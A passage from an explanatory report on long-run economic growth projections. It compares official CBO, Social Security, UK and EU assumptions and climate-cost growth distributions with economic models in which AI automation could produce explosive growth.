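In the 2024 edition, faster TFP growth made output after 30 years nearly 17 percent higher than in the baseline, and slower TFP growth made it about 14 percent lower. Each difference amounts to about half a percentage point of GDP growth a year. Applying these differences to the 1.7 percent growth rate implied by the latest debt figures gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.2 percent.

This range is narrow. Even the upper scenario has slower growth than the US had from 2019 to 2024, when real GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year despite the pandemic. The comparison is slightly unfair, since 30-year averages vary less than five-year ones and the workforce will grow more slowly. But CBO's own probability estimates also suggest more uncertainty, with a two-thirds chance that GDP growth in current dollars will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the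 end of 2036. That band is 2.4 percentage points wide, though part of the width reflects uncertainty about inflation.

CBO attaches no probabilities to the 30-year scenarios, so their spread, like that of the SSPs, is not a forecast range. The scenarios show how much the budget depends on a given assumption, and a change of half a percentage point works well for that.

The other economic scenarios vary interest rates and the effect of borrowing on private investment. In the 2024 edition, doubling that effect, so that each borrowed dollar displaces 66 cents of investment, raised debt to 307 percent of GDP. The 2023 edition of CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy* did not report specific outcomes once debt passed 250 percent, because CBO could not say with confidence how the economy would behave at levels so far beyond historical experience. Growth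 of 30 percent a year would also be far beyond historical experience, but none of the scenarios comes close to it.

CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) tests four economic changes over ten years, all chosen because they make deficits larger. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to total deficits of $24.4 trillion, an increase of at most 1.6 percent.

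### Social Security's path to 2100

Social Security depends mainly on a tax on wages, so its trustees have to estimate how many people will work decades from now and how much they will earn. Actuaries at the Social Security Administration prepare three sets of assumptions. The intermediate set is the trustees' best estimate and their baseline. The "low-cost" set assumes faster growth and is favorable to the program's finances, while the "high-cost" set is unfavorable.

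Real GDP in these projections is the number of workers times average hours worked times output per hour, which the trustees call productivity. Unlike TFP, this measure of productivity includes the benefit of having more capital per worker. The table uses figures from the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*. OASDI is Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance, the formal name for Social Security. The employment growth rates for the low-cost and high-cost sets are approximate and derived from the other rows, and the last row compounds the report's growth rates from 2025 onward.

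| | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 1.93% | 1.63% | 1.33% |
| Growth in weekly hours per worker | 0.05% | −0.05% | −0.15% |
| Employment growth, 2035–2100 | 0.5% | 0.1% | −0.4% |
| Real GDP growth, 2035–2100 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Economy in 2100 compared with 2025 | 6.4 times | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |

Productivity accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the 1.7-point gap in GDP growth between the low-cost and high-cost sets of assumptions. Employment accounts for about 0.9 points, mostly through population growth, since the share of people who work hardly differs between the sets. The trustees' range therefore depends more on assumptions about births, deaths and immigration than on assumptions about technology.

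The intermediate productivity rate is a weighted average across sectors, which the actuaries explain in the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). Nonfarm business and farming together make up 76 percent of GDP, and the trustees assume that output per hour in both will grow by 2 percent a year. Households account for another 7 percent, mostly the estimated rental value of homes that people own, and grow at the same rate as the whole economy. Government and nonprofit institutions account for the remaining 17 percent and have zero growth. If g is productivity growth for the whole economy, then:

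g = 0.76 × 2.00 + 0.07 × g + 0.17 × 0

which gives g = 1.52 / 0.93, or 1.63 percent.

The zero arises because government offices and nonprofits mostly do not sell what they produce, so statisticians value their output by what it costs to provide. If AI allowed a tax office to process twice as many returns with the same staff, measured output per hour there would not change. With the sector weights fixed, 10 percent productivity growth in nonfarm business and farming would appear as only about 8 percent for the whole economy.

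Social Security's actuaries base the 2 percent rate for nonfarm business on past growth in that sector's output per hour, which averaged 1.88 percent a year over the six complete business cycles from 1969 to 2019 and 2.03 percent from 1959 to 2024. They make little use of older data, which they consider less reliable, and they try to exclude gains that cannot recur. For example, workers leaving low-productivity farms used to raise the national average, but farming now accounts for only 1.4 percent of hours worked.

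Over shorter periods, productivity growth has varied more than the trustees' three sets of assumptions do. For the whole economy it averaged 2.78 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, well above the low-cost rate, and 1.28 percent from 1973 to 1995, slightly below the high-cost rate. Over the 65 years from 1959 to 2024, fast and slow periods partly canceled out, and growth averaged 1.78 percent, within the trustees' range. That average supports their range only if future periods of fast growth also end, as the earlier ones did.

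### What the trustees assume about AI and work

In their 2026 memorandum, the actuaries see an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They cite a 2025 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that AI could raise productivity growth substantially over the coming decade. They find no consensus on how large the effect will be or how long it will last, and they leave their productivity assumption unchanged from 2025.

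They argue that the assumption already has room for AI. Productivity grew by only 1.20 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, so reaching the trustees' assumed 1.63 percent requires some source of faster growth, which could be AI. This is reasonable if AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. The argument is less convincing given recent data, because productivity growth averaged 1.90 percent from 2019 to 2024, already above the assumed rate. If that pace reflects a lasting improvement, any gain from AI would come on top of it.

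The assumptions about work may matter more for Social Security than the one about productivity. In 2025, workers and the self-employed received about 58 percent of GDP as pay and benefits. The trustees expect that share to rise to 61.2 percent by 2035 and stay there until 2100. Even in the high-cost set, it rises to 60.5 percent. If it stayed at 58 percent, total labor income would be about 5 percent lower than in the intermediate set with the same GDP. Unemployment settles at 3.5, 4.5 or 5.5 percent, depending on the set. None of the three sets describes an economy in which machines replace a large part of the workforce, so the high-cost set does not show what would happen to the program's finances if AI raised output while reducing wages.

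CBO projects slower productivity growth than the Social Security trustees, even though CBO adds an explicit amount for AI and the trustees add nothing. The Social Security Administration compares the trustees' 1.63 percent a year with CBO's March 2025 projection of 1.32 percent for 2035 to 2055. Adding 0.1 percentage points to CBO's rate would still leave it below the trustees' rate. The White House budget office projected 2.41 percent for 2035. For nonfarm business alone, the trustees assume 2 percent, while the forecasting firms S&P Global and Moody's Analytics projected 2.04 and 2.13 percent. These forecasts differ more because of the choice of historical period and the outlook for the workforce than because of views on AI.

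### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Official projections in Europe also assume steady growth. In its 2024 report on fiscal risks, Britain's independent forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, looked 50 years ahead and assumed that productivity would eventually grow by 1.5 percent a year, slightly less than the US trustees assume. The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report, which projects pension, health and care costs to 2070, assumes that TFP growth in every member country will converge to 0.8 percent a year. With a labor exponent of 0.65, the formula from the first section gives growth in output per hour of about 1.2 percent a year. As in the OECD's SSP projections, poorer countries grow faster while they catch up and then slow to the common rate. The working-age population also shrinks in much of the EU, so total output grows more slowly than output per hour.

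## Probability distributions for growth used in climate cost estimates

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today warms the planet for centuries, and economists call the money value of the resulting damage the social cost of carbon. It is an average over possible futures, so a single baseline projection like CBO's is not enough to calculate it. Some economists have therefore estimated probability distributions for growth. In the three best-known distributions, explosive growth has a probability of practically zero, though this is partly because of choices the economists made before looking at any evidence about AI.

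### A model fitted to the twentieth century

*An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses real GDP per person for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. These countries hold 97 percent of the world's population, but at most 52 of them have data for any year before 1950.

Recessions and measurement errors cause short-term swings in annual GDP figures that matter little for the year 2100. To remove these swings, Müller and colleagues fit a straight line and 15 slow waves to the logarithm of each country's income and keep only the fitted curve, which leaves out movements that last less than about 15 years. For a country with complete data, this reduces 118 annual figures to 17 numbers for the level, the slope and the size of each wave.

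They then split each country's income into a frontier that all countries share and the country's own distance from it. The frontier follows average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The distances change very slowly, and a typical one takes more than 200 years to halve.

The chance of explosive growth depends mainly on how the frontier moves:

frontier growth in year t = m(t) + a short-lived shock

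m(t) = (1−ρ)·μ + ρ·m(t−1) + e(t)

Here m is the underlying growth rate, μ (mu) is its long-run average, and ρ (rho) is slightly less than 1. Each year m moves part of the way back toward μ and also changes by a small random amount, e. Half of any departure from μ fades within roughly 50 to 150 years. Growth can therefore stay unusually fast for decades, but fast growth cannot cause still faster growth, because the equation for m includes neither income nor research.

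The width of the tails depends on the standard deviation of m, which measures its typical distance from its average. A record of 118 years contains too few slow swings to measure this well. Müller and colleagues' estimate therefore comes mostly from their prior, a distribution chosen before fitting the data, and the data barely changed it. The prior allows a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 percentage points, with a mean of about 1. They chose it because the range within one point of 1.9 percent covers the growth rates that rich countries had over periods of several decades in the twentieth century.

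The resulting median for frontier growth over the next 100 years is 1.9 percent a year, with a two-thirds chance of a rate between 0.9 and 2.7 percent. Halving the prior narrows that range to 1.3 to 2.6 percent, and raising it by half widens it to 0.5 to 2.9 percent. The economists acknowledge that "others might have different priors". Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) still call the uncertainty "very wide" in the published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. The range is wide compared with CBO's 30-year scenarios, but its upper end is far below 10 percent.

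Their parameters also give a rough estimate for a single decade. The wandering of m has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the short-lived shocks, averaged over ten years, have about the same standard deviation (3.3 divided by the square root of 10). Together they give a decade's average growth a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A decade of 10 percent growth in the rich countries is then about five standard deviations above the median, which on a bell curve has a probability of less than one in a million. Uncertainty about the parameters might raise that to one in tens of thousands. A decade at 30 percent is more than fifteen standard deviations above the median, so its probability is effectively zero.

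These odds hold only if growth works the same way in the coming century as it did in the last one. The data start in 1900, when most of the long rise in growth rates that Davidson's explosive growth story depends on had already happened.

Müller and colleagues tested the model by refitting it with data that ended in 1977, 1987 or 1997 and forecasting the following decades. In all six forecasts, actual frontier growth was somewhat below the median, between the 20th and 41st percentiles. That is a reasonable result for the middle of the distribution. But like the test Burgess and colleagues ran on their equation, this one covers only steady growth, so it is weak evidence about the upper tail.

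### Ten economists and the RFF projections

Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, combined this model with the judgment of ten economists to make projections to 2300. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes the results, the RFF Socioeconomic Projections (RFF-SPs), which cover income, population and emissions.

RFF interviewed the economists one at a time in 2019 and 2020, for about two hours each. The panel included Daron Acemoglu, Charles Jones, Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson and Gordon have long disagreed about how much digital technology will raise productivity. Each panelist estimated GDP per person in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, giving a median and the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles. RFF asked them to leave out the effects of further climate change and climate policy, which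 other parts of the calculation would add.

The panelists' answers did not count equally. All but one, who declined, took a test of 11 questions with known answers, such as China's average growth from 1980 to 2017 and the average error of CBO's five-year forecasts, giving a median and a 90 percent range for each. Panelists scored higher if their ranges contained the true answer about as often as they should have and, to a lesser extent, if their ranges were narrow. Six of the nine who took the test passed. Based on the scores Rennert and colleagues published, the top three hold 74 percent of the total weight.

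The test is a sensible way to find economists who know the limits of their knowledge about ordinary growth. But someone who judges Chinese growth statistics well may not be good at judging the chance of a technological break with the past.

The panelists most often chose rapid technological progress as a driver of high growth, followed by regional cooperation and medical advances. Some gave wide ranges because they explicitly allowed for events with no historical precedent, or only a partial one. The summary of their reasons does not single out AI, and the interviews took place about two years before the release of ChatGPT.

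The panel's median was lower than the statistical model's at every date, and its range was narrower. The panelists considered sustained growth above 4 percent highly unlikely but not impossible. For average growth from 2020 to 2300, their combined 1st percentile was −0.6 percent a year and their 99th was 4.4 percent.

### How the projections exclude faster paths

RFF merged the two sources by making some of the statistical model's 2,000 simulated futures more likely and others less likely until the totals matched its targets. Up to 2030, the targets come from the model alone. The panel's weight in the targets then rises linearly to 100 percent in 2200, reaching about 41 percent in 2100.

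This procedure changes the weights on existing paths and never adds new ones. If a panelist had given a 5 percent chance to a decade of 30 percent growth, that answer could only have shifted weight toward the fastest paths in a model of twentieth-century growth.

RFF also capped the fastest paths. For each horizon up to 150 years, Rennert and colleagues looked up the fastest growth in income per person that any country had sustained for that long. The record for 50 years is 7.0 percent a year, in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008. Over 100 years no country had exceeded 3 percent, so for long horizons they used a looser limit of 5.1 percent, the 99.5th percentile of the panel's answers. They lowered incomes that exceeded these limits to the highest level allowed, which affected less than 1 percent of the values.

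One defense of the cap on growth is that 5 percent a year until 2300 would multiply income more than 800,000 times, to an average of over $10 billion per person, which does sound absurd. But growth of 30 percent a year would produce the same multiple in 52 years, so anyone who accepts this argument has already ruled out sustained explosive growth. The other defense, that no country has ever grown so fast for so long, is true but assumes that future growth can't be faster or last longer than past growth.

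In the finished projections, world income per person grows by an average of about 1.6 percent a year between 2030 and 2100, and by about 1.1 percent after 2200. Median growth to 2100 is slightly faster than in SSP3. The 90 percent range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, includes SSP5's growth of roughly 3 percent a year.

### The Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus survey

A separate group of economists relied on expert opinion alone. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2015) presented interim results from 11 experts. Each expert estimated average annual growth in GDP per person for the world and its main regions, giving the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The experts saw historical growth rates for 1900 to 2000 as background.

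The researchers fitted a bell curve to each expert's answers and another to the averaged answers. For world growth from 2010 to 2100, the combined curve had a mean of 2.3 percent and a standard deviation of 1.15 points. The experts' individual means ran from 0.6 to 4.3 percent. In the final paper, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus put the median at 2.1 percent and the standard deviation at 1.1 points. Rennert and colleagues note that Christensen and his coauthors found that the SSPs understate the range of growth experts expect.

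The final curve gives a century of 10 percent growth a probability of less than one in a trillion, but no expert in the survey gave that estimate. The questions stopped at the 90th percentile, so the shape of the curve determines every probability above it. An expert who thought explosive growth had a 5 percent chance could have given the same five numbers as one who thought it impossible.

### The chances of 10 and 30 percent growth

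The table compares the three distributions. The outer figures for the Christensen survey come from its bell curve.

| Source | What it covers | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Rich-country frontier, next 100 years | 0.9% (17th percentile) | 1.9% | 2.7% (84th) |
| RFF panel | OECD countries, 2020–2300 | −0.6% (1st) | Below the statistical model's | 4.4% (99th) |
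| Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus | World, 2010–2100 | 0.7% (10th) | 2.1% | 3.5% (90th) |

The highest of these figures, 4.4 percent, is less than half of 10 percent and about a seventh of the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. All three distributions assign effectively zero probability to growth averaging either 10 or 30 percent for the rest of the century, and the cap in the RFF-SPs makes both probabilities exactly zero.

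But few people who expect an AI boom expect it to last that long, and a short boom changes a long average much less. Suppose income per person grows by 1.6 percent a year from 2020 to 2100, except during one fast decade. If growth in that decade is 10 percent a year, the 80-year average is 2.6 percent, well inside all the distributions. If it is 30 percent a year, the average is 4.8 percent, beyond what the RFF panel thought likely but below the 5.1 percent cap.

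One decade of 30 percent annual growth would raise average growth over the Christensen survey's 90-year period to 4.4 percent a year. The survey's bell curve implies about a 2 percent chance of average growth at least that high. That figure covers every path to that average, including steady 4.4 percent growth for all 90 years, so the chance of an explosive decade could be far smaller.

The figures for 2300 are even less informative about short booms. Thirty years at 30 percent followed by 250 years at 1.6 percent would average 4.3 percent, just under the RFF panel's 99th percentile. The RFF-SPs' near-term cap is stricter and holds average growth over 50 years to 7.0 percent. One decade at 30 percent and four at 1.6 percent would average 6.7 percent, while two decades at 30 percent would exceed the cap. The cap therefore allows a single explosive decade, but the model behind the RFF-SPs has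 no mechanism that would produce one.

### From growth projections to the official price of carbon

To calculate the social cost of carbon, economists project income, population and emissions, then the warming that follows, then the damage in dollars. They repeat the calculation with slightly more carbon dioxide. The social cost is the added damage per extra tonne, converted to its value today. Faster growth can raise emissions and the value of what warming destroys, but it can also reduce the weight given to future losses, since richer people can bear them more easily.

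From 2010, US agencies estimated the social cost of carbon using five equally weighted scenarios, and assumed that growth after 2100 would decline linearly to zero in 2300. The government's interim estimate in 2021 was $51 per tonne of CO2. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* then replaced the five scenarios with the Resources for the Future Socioeconomic Projections (RFF-SPs), because the old set did not cover the uncertainty about income, population and emissions.

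The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the RFF-SPs for its estimates in 2023. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives a central figure of $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. Much of the increase over earlier estimates comes from new damage estimates and a lower discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future losses, so it does not measure the effect of the new growth projections. Rennert and colleagues found that paths with slow growth contribute substantially to the total, so excluding the fastest paths probably affects the estimate less than excluding the slowest would.

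Federal use of the RFF-SPs was brief. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the group of agencies that set the government-wide social cost of carbon and withdrew its estimates. It also told EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from permit and regulatory decisions. In May 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly requires it. Under that policy, US agencies entered 2026 with no routine use for the RFF-SPs, which had been the only long-range growth projections in federal rulemaking with probabilities to 2300.

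## How automation can produce explosive growth in economic models

The probability distributions behind climate cost estimates assign almost no probability to explosive growth, partly because the models that produce them have no mechanism for it. In some other growth models, higher output funds more of the inputs that produce it, so growth can accelerate. Economists who take these models seriously often start from history, because world growth accelerated for thousands of years.

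### A curve fitted to 12,000 years of output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, another study for Open Philanthropy, fitted one equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion a year in constant dollars. Without its random shocks, the equation is:

growth rate of Y = a·Y^b

Y is world output, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b were zero, the growth rate would be constant. The points Roodman gives along the fitted curve imply that b is about 0.56. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

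When doubling times shrink like this, output becomes infinite on a definite date. If one doubling takes nine years, the next takes about six and the one after that about four, and infinitely many doublings fit into 28 years. Starting from 2019, output would become infinite in 2047. The full version of the model, which includes random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, also gives a median date of 2047, with a margin of error of 16 years. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent, and got a median of 2043 with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

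Output cannot become infinite, so Roodman takes the predicted date as a sign that the equation stops working before then because it leaves something out. For example, new ideas take time to spread, which rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. In another of Roodman's simulations, the growing economy uses up its natural resources and output collapses.

The early data are a serious weakness. The figure for 10,000 BCE multiplies a guessed population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400, and the next data point is 5,000 years later. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so for most of the period the output series mainly reflects population. At best, the early figures show that larger populations grew faster.

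Even if the figures are roughly right, growth may have jumped once instead of rising smoothly. Davidson notes that most research on very long-run growth describes a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. One of Roodman's tests supports that view. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. Similar tests for 1870 and 1913 also put actual output above the 90th percentile. On the other side, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that developed in isolation. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. The probability of that match occurring by chance is 1 in 120, though five regions is a very small sample.

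The other problem is that, by Davidson's reckoning, world output has grown more slowly since about 1960 than the model implies. The fitted curve has output doubling in the nine years after 2019, but the previous doubling took 19 years. This kind of extrapolation has failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

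### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson explains both the long acceleration and its end with a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes rather than population, which broke the loop. Growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent a year.

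Another possibility is that growth stopped accelerating because new ideas became harder to find. Davidson tested this with several growth models and concluded that it probably was not the main cause. If population had kept rising with output, growth in those models would have continued to accelerate even though research was getting harder. But Davidson still considers the question open.

If the population explanation is right, extrapolating Roodman's curve to 2047 is unjustified, because its central assumption stopped being true more than a century ago. The curve would become relevant again only if there were another way to turn output into labor, which AI and robots might provide.

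### Labor that an economy can build

Economists call an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, because a richer economy can buy more machines. To see why capital alone is not enough, take the production function from the first section, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), and hold labor and TFP fixed. Capital then grows at the rate:

s·Y/K − δ

Here, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. Because of diminishing returns, Y/K falls as capital accumulates. Eventually, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops.

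If AI systems and robots can do every task that people do, L becomes the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers, and the economy can build as many machine workers as it can afford. Doubling both K and L doubles output, so investment in machines no longer has diminishing returns. Output then grows at a constant rate as long as nothing else runs short, even without new ideas.

How fast it grows depends mainly on the cost of a machine worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked this out with data for the US economy. Before subtracting wear and tear, their formula is roughly:

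growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

The cost c is what an economy pays for the hardware to replace one worker. One estimate of c is $15,000, based on AI chip prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, if people invest 20 percent of output, growth is 30 percent a year, just enough to count as explosive.

That result is very sensitive to costs. If the brain does ten times as many calculations as assumed, c rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out robots, but mention that industrial robots cost about $100,000 each. If every machine worker needed one at that price, growth would be about 7 percent.

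They also treat wear and tear as negligible, but say that if machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, people would have to invest 40 percent of output to keep growth at 30 percent. AI chips may well lose value that fast. If they do, and other capital loses 5 percent a year, investing 20 percent of output gives growth of only about 8 percent.

Falling prices, however, would raise the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the cost of a calculation halves about every two and a half years. After ten years, the same machine worker would cost a sixteenth as much, and the formula would give a growth rate seven times higher. So explosive growth requires machine workers to be cheap, including any bodies they need, but it does not require AI to invent anything.

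### When machines also do research

If AI systems can do every job, they can also do research, and then TFP is no longer fixed. Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

I is the amount spent on research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra spending speeds up progress, and φ (phi) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. Their ratio, r = λ/φ, measures the returns to research. A permanent 1 percent rise in research spending eventually raises TFP by r percent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy.

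Suppose output rises by 1 percent. The economy can afford 1 percent more research, which eventually raises TFP, and therefore output, by r percent. It can also afford 1 percent more of every accumulable input, which raises output by d percent, where d is the sum of those inputs' exponents in the production function. The original 1 percent therefore leads to a further rise of r + d percent. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that the outcome depends on whether this total is above or below 1:

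| Returns | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| r + d above 1 | Each round of growth is larger than the last, so growth accelerates |
| r + d equal to 1 | Growth is steady |
| r + d below 1 | Growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as population, keeps rising |

Today capital is the only major input that can be accumulated, so d is about 0.375 and r + d is about 0.7. Growth therefore depends on having more workers and researchers, and should slow as population growth slows. Davidson finds this slowdown highly plausible if AI does not replace human labor.

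If machines could do all the work, d would rise to 1, and any positive return to research would make growth accelerate. Growth would still accelerate if some inputs, such as land, were fixed, as long as their exponents added up to less than 0.32.

The table also shows why steady growth is hard to explain. Steady growth requires r + d to equal exactly 1, and Davidson found no convincing reason why it would. Official projections avoid the problem because they assume a TFP growth rate instead of explaining it.

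But the condition concerns only whether growth accelerates, so an economy could meet it and still take a century to reach 30 percent growth, or run out of something essential first. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that acceleration might be brief and might end before growth reached 30 percent.

### An example, year by year

Three hypothetical economies each start with output of 100 and machines worth 133. Each invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its machines wear out every year. In the first year, each buys 20 worth of machines and loses about 7, so its stock of machines grows by 10 percent.

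In the first economy, people still do the work, and both their number and TFP are fixed. With α at 0.375, 10 percent more machines raise output by 3.6 percent. In the second, machines can do all the work, so 10 percent more machines raise output by 10 percent.

In the third, machines also do research, and the economy spends a constant share of output on it. TFP grows by 1 percent in the first year, so output grows by 11.1 percent (1.10 × 1.01 = 1.111). In the second year, the research budget is 11.1 percent larger. Ideas have become harder to find, with r at 0.32, but the larger budget more than offsets this, and TFP grows by 1.08 percent. Higher TFP also leaves more output to invest, so the stock of machines grows by 10.15 percent, and output growth rises to 11.3 percent.

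| Year | Growth with fixed labor | Growth with machine labor | Growth with machine labor and research | Output with machine labor and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 10% | 11.1% | 111 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10% | 11.3% | 124 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 10% | 11.6% | 138 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 10% | 11.9% | 154 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10% | 12.2% | 173 |
| 6 | 2.4% | 10% | 12.5% | 195 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 10% | 12.9% | 220 |
| 8 | 2.1% | 10% | 13.2% | 249 |
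| 9 | 2.0% | 10% | 13.7% | 283 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% | 14.1% | 323 |
| 15 | 1.4% | 10% | 17.1% | 672 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 10% | 21.9% | 1,656 |
| 25 | 0.8% | 10% | 30.2% | 5,350 |

With machine labor and research, growth becomes explosive in year 25, when output is more than 50 times its starting level. By then, output is about 11 times its starting level with machine labor alone and 1.6 times with fixed labor.

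The growth rates in this example depend heavily on the starting values. Its machines are cheap, worth 133, or 1.33 times the 100 they help produce each year. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, capital is worth about three and a half times annual output. At that ratio, the economy with machine labor alone would grow by only 0.7 percent a year, because nearly all its investment would go to replacing worn-out machines. Most of the early growth in the example comes from cheap machine workers, and research makes growth accelerate.

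### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Davidson concluded in a 2021 report that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth by 2100. Such growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technology to use. If AI robots could do everything human workers do, at lower cost, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth at more than one in three.

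Davidson answers the objection that 30 percent growth has no precedent by noting that 0.3 percent and 3 percent were also unprecedented when the world first reached them. Davidson takes other objections more seriously. In 2021, economic data showed no sign of an approaching acceleration, which Davidson counted as evidence against explosive growth within about 20 years. A bottleneck (a task or input that an economy cannot automate or expand quickly) could also hold growth down. Davidson thinks a bottleneck probably would not keep growth below 30 percent, but admits having spent very little time on the question.

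The one-in-three figure applies only if the robots exist. To get an overall probability, it must be multiplied by the chance that people build them in time, which Davidson cites estimates of 15 to 70 percent for by 2080. The result is a probability of explosive growth of roughly 5 to 23 percent. This is a rough lower bound, because Davidson's figure is "more than" one-third and people could also build the robots between 2080 and 2100.

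In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note that in 2020 the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026, the median had moved to 2032. They also think published growth estimates vary so much largely because AI researchers expect such AI and most economists do not. If so, much of the dispute is about technology, and the two groups might disagree less about what would follow if it arrived.

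### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu go further than Davidson. They think that if AI can do nearly all the work people do now, explosive growth by 2100 is "about as likely as not", which they define as a 33 to 66 percent chance.

Besides machine labor and the research feedback, they describe a third route, a one-time jump in output. Suppose AI makes most tasks almost free but people still have to do a fraction f of them. The size of the jump depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), a number that says how easily one task can replace another. Below 1, the scarce tasks limit output. If workers move to the tasks that remain, output multiplies by:

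(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With a tenth of tasks left to people and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, that increase would take about 17.5 years. If it took 80 years, growth would average only about 6 percent a year, so the increase counts as explosive growth only if automation is fast.

They then estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. They give five of them a 10 to 33 percent chance:

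- Governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last for decades in every major country, and note that Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed to stop industrial technology from spreading.
- Land, energy or some other input might not expand fast enough. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold.
- Automation might be slow, especially for physical work.
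- AI might be too unreliable or unsafe for companies to use without human supervision.
- Official statistics might fail to record the growth.

They give the other four objections a 1 to 10 percent chance. These are that research might be harder than past data suggest, that people might prefer goods and services made by other people, that AI might raise growth no more than electricity or computers did, and that physical limits might stop growth early. They reject the comparison with electricity because no earlier technology turned labor into something an economy can build.

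These odds are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9 and 57 percent, or about 24 percent using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are related, because AI good enough to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the others. This is reasonable, but they do not measure how closely the objections are related, so the final figure is largely a judgment. They also put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", which fits the rest of their estimate only if they consider widespread automation itself very likely.

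### Epoch AI's GATE model

A model of how AI develops could replace some of those judgments with calculations. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, describes a model that links AI and the economy. It is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists use to link the climate and the economy.

The model starts with investment, which pays for AI chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the number of calculations available, adjusted for improvements in software. Some of this compute trains AI systems, and more training lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The rest runs those systems as digital workers, which produce output alongside people and ordinary capital. Part of that output is reinvested in AI.

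Users choose the inputs, and the model gives year-by-year paths for output, consumption, investment and automation. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, with the aim of giving households the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Epoch AI's documentation lists the default settings, including:

| Input | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 calculations | Full automation comes later |
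| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | About 0.6 | Tasks left to people hold output back less |
| Exponent for the extra cost of expanding computing capacity quickly | 4 | AI expands more slowly |
| Returns to research on chips | 5.2 | Chips improve faster |

The training requirement is about 63 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025, although better software can supply part of the increase. The requirement is also very uncertain. Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range.

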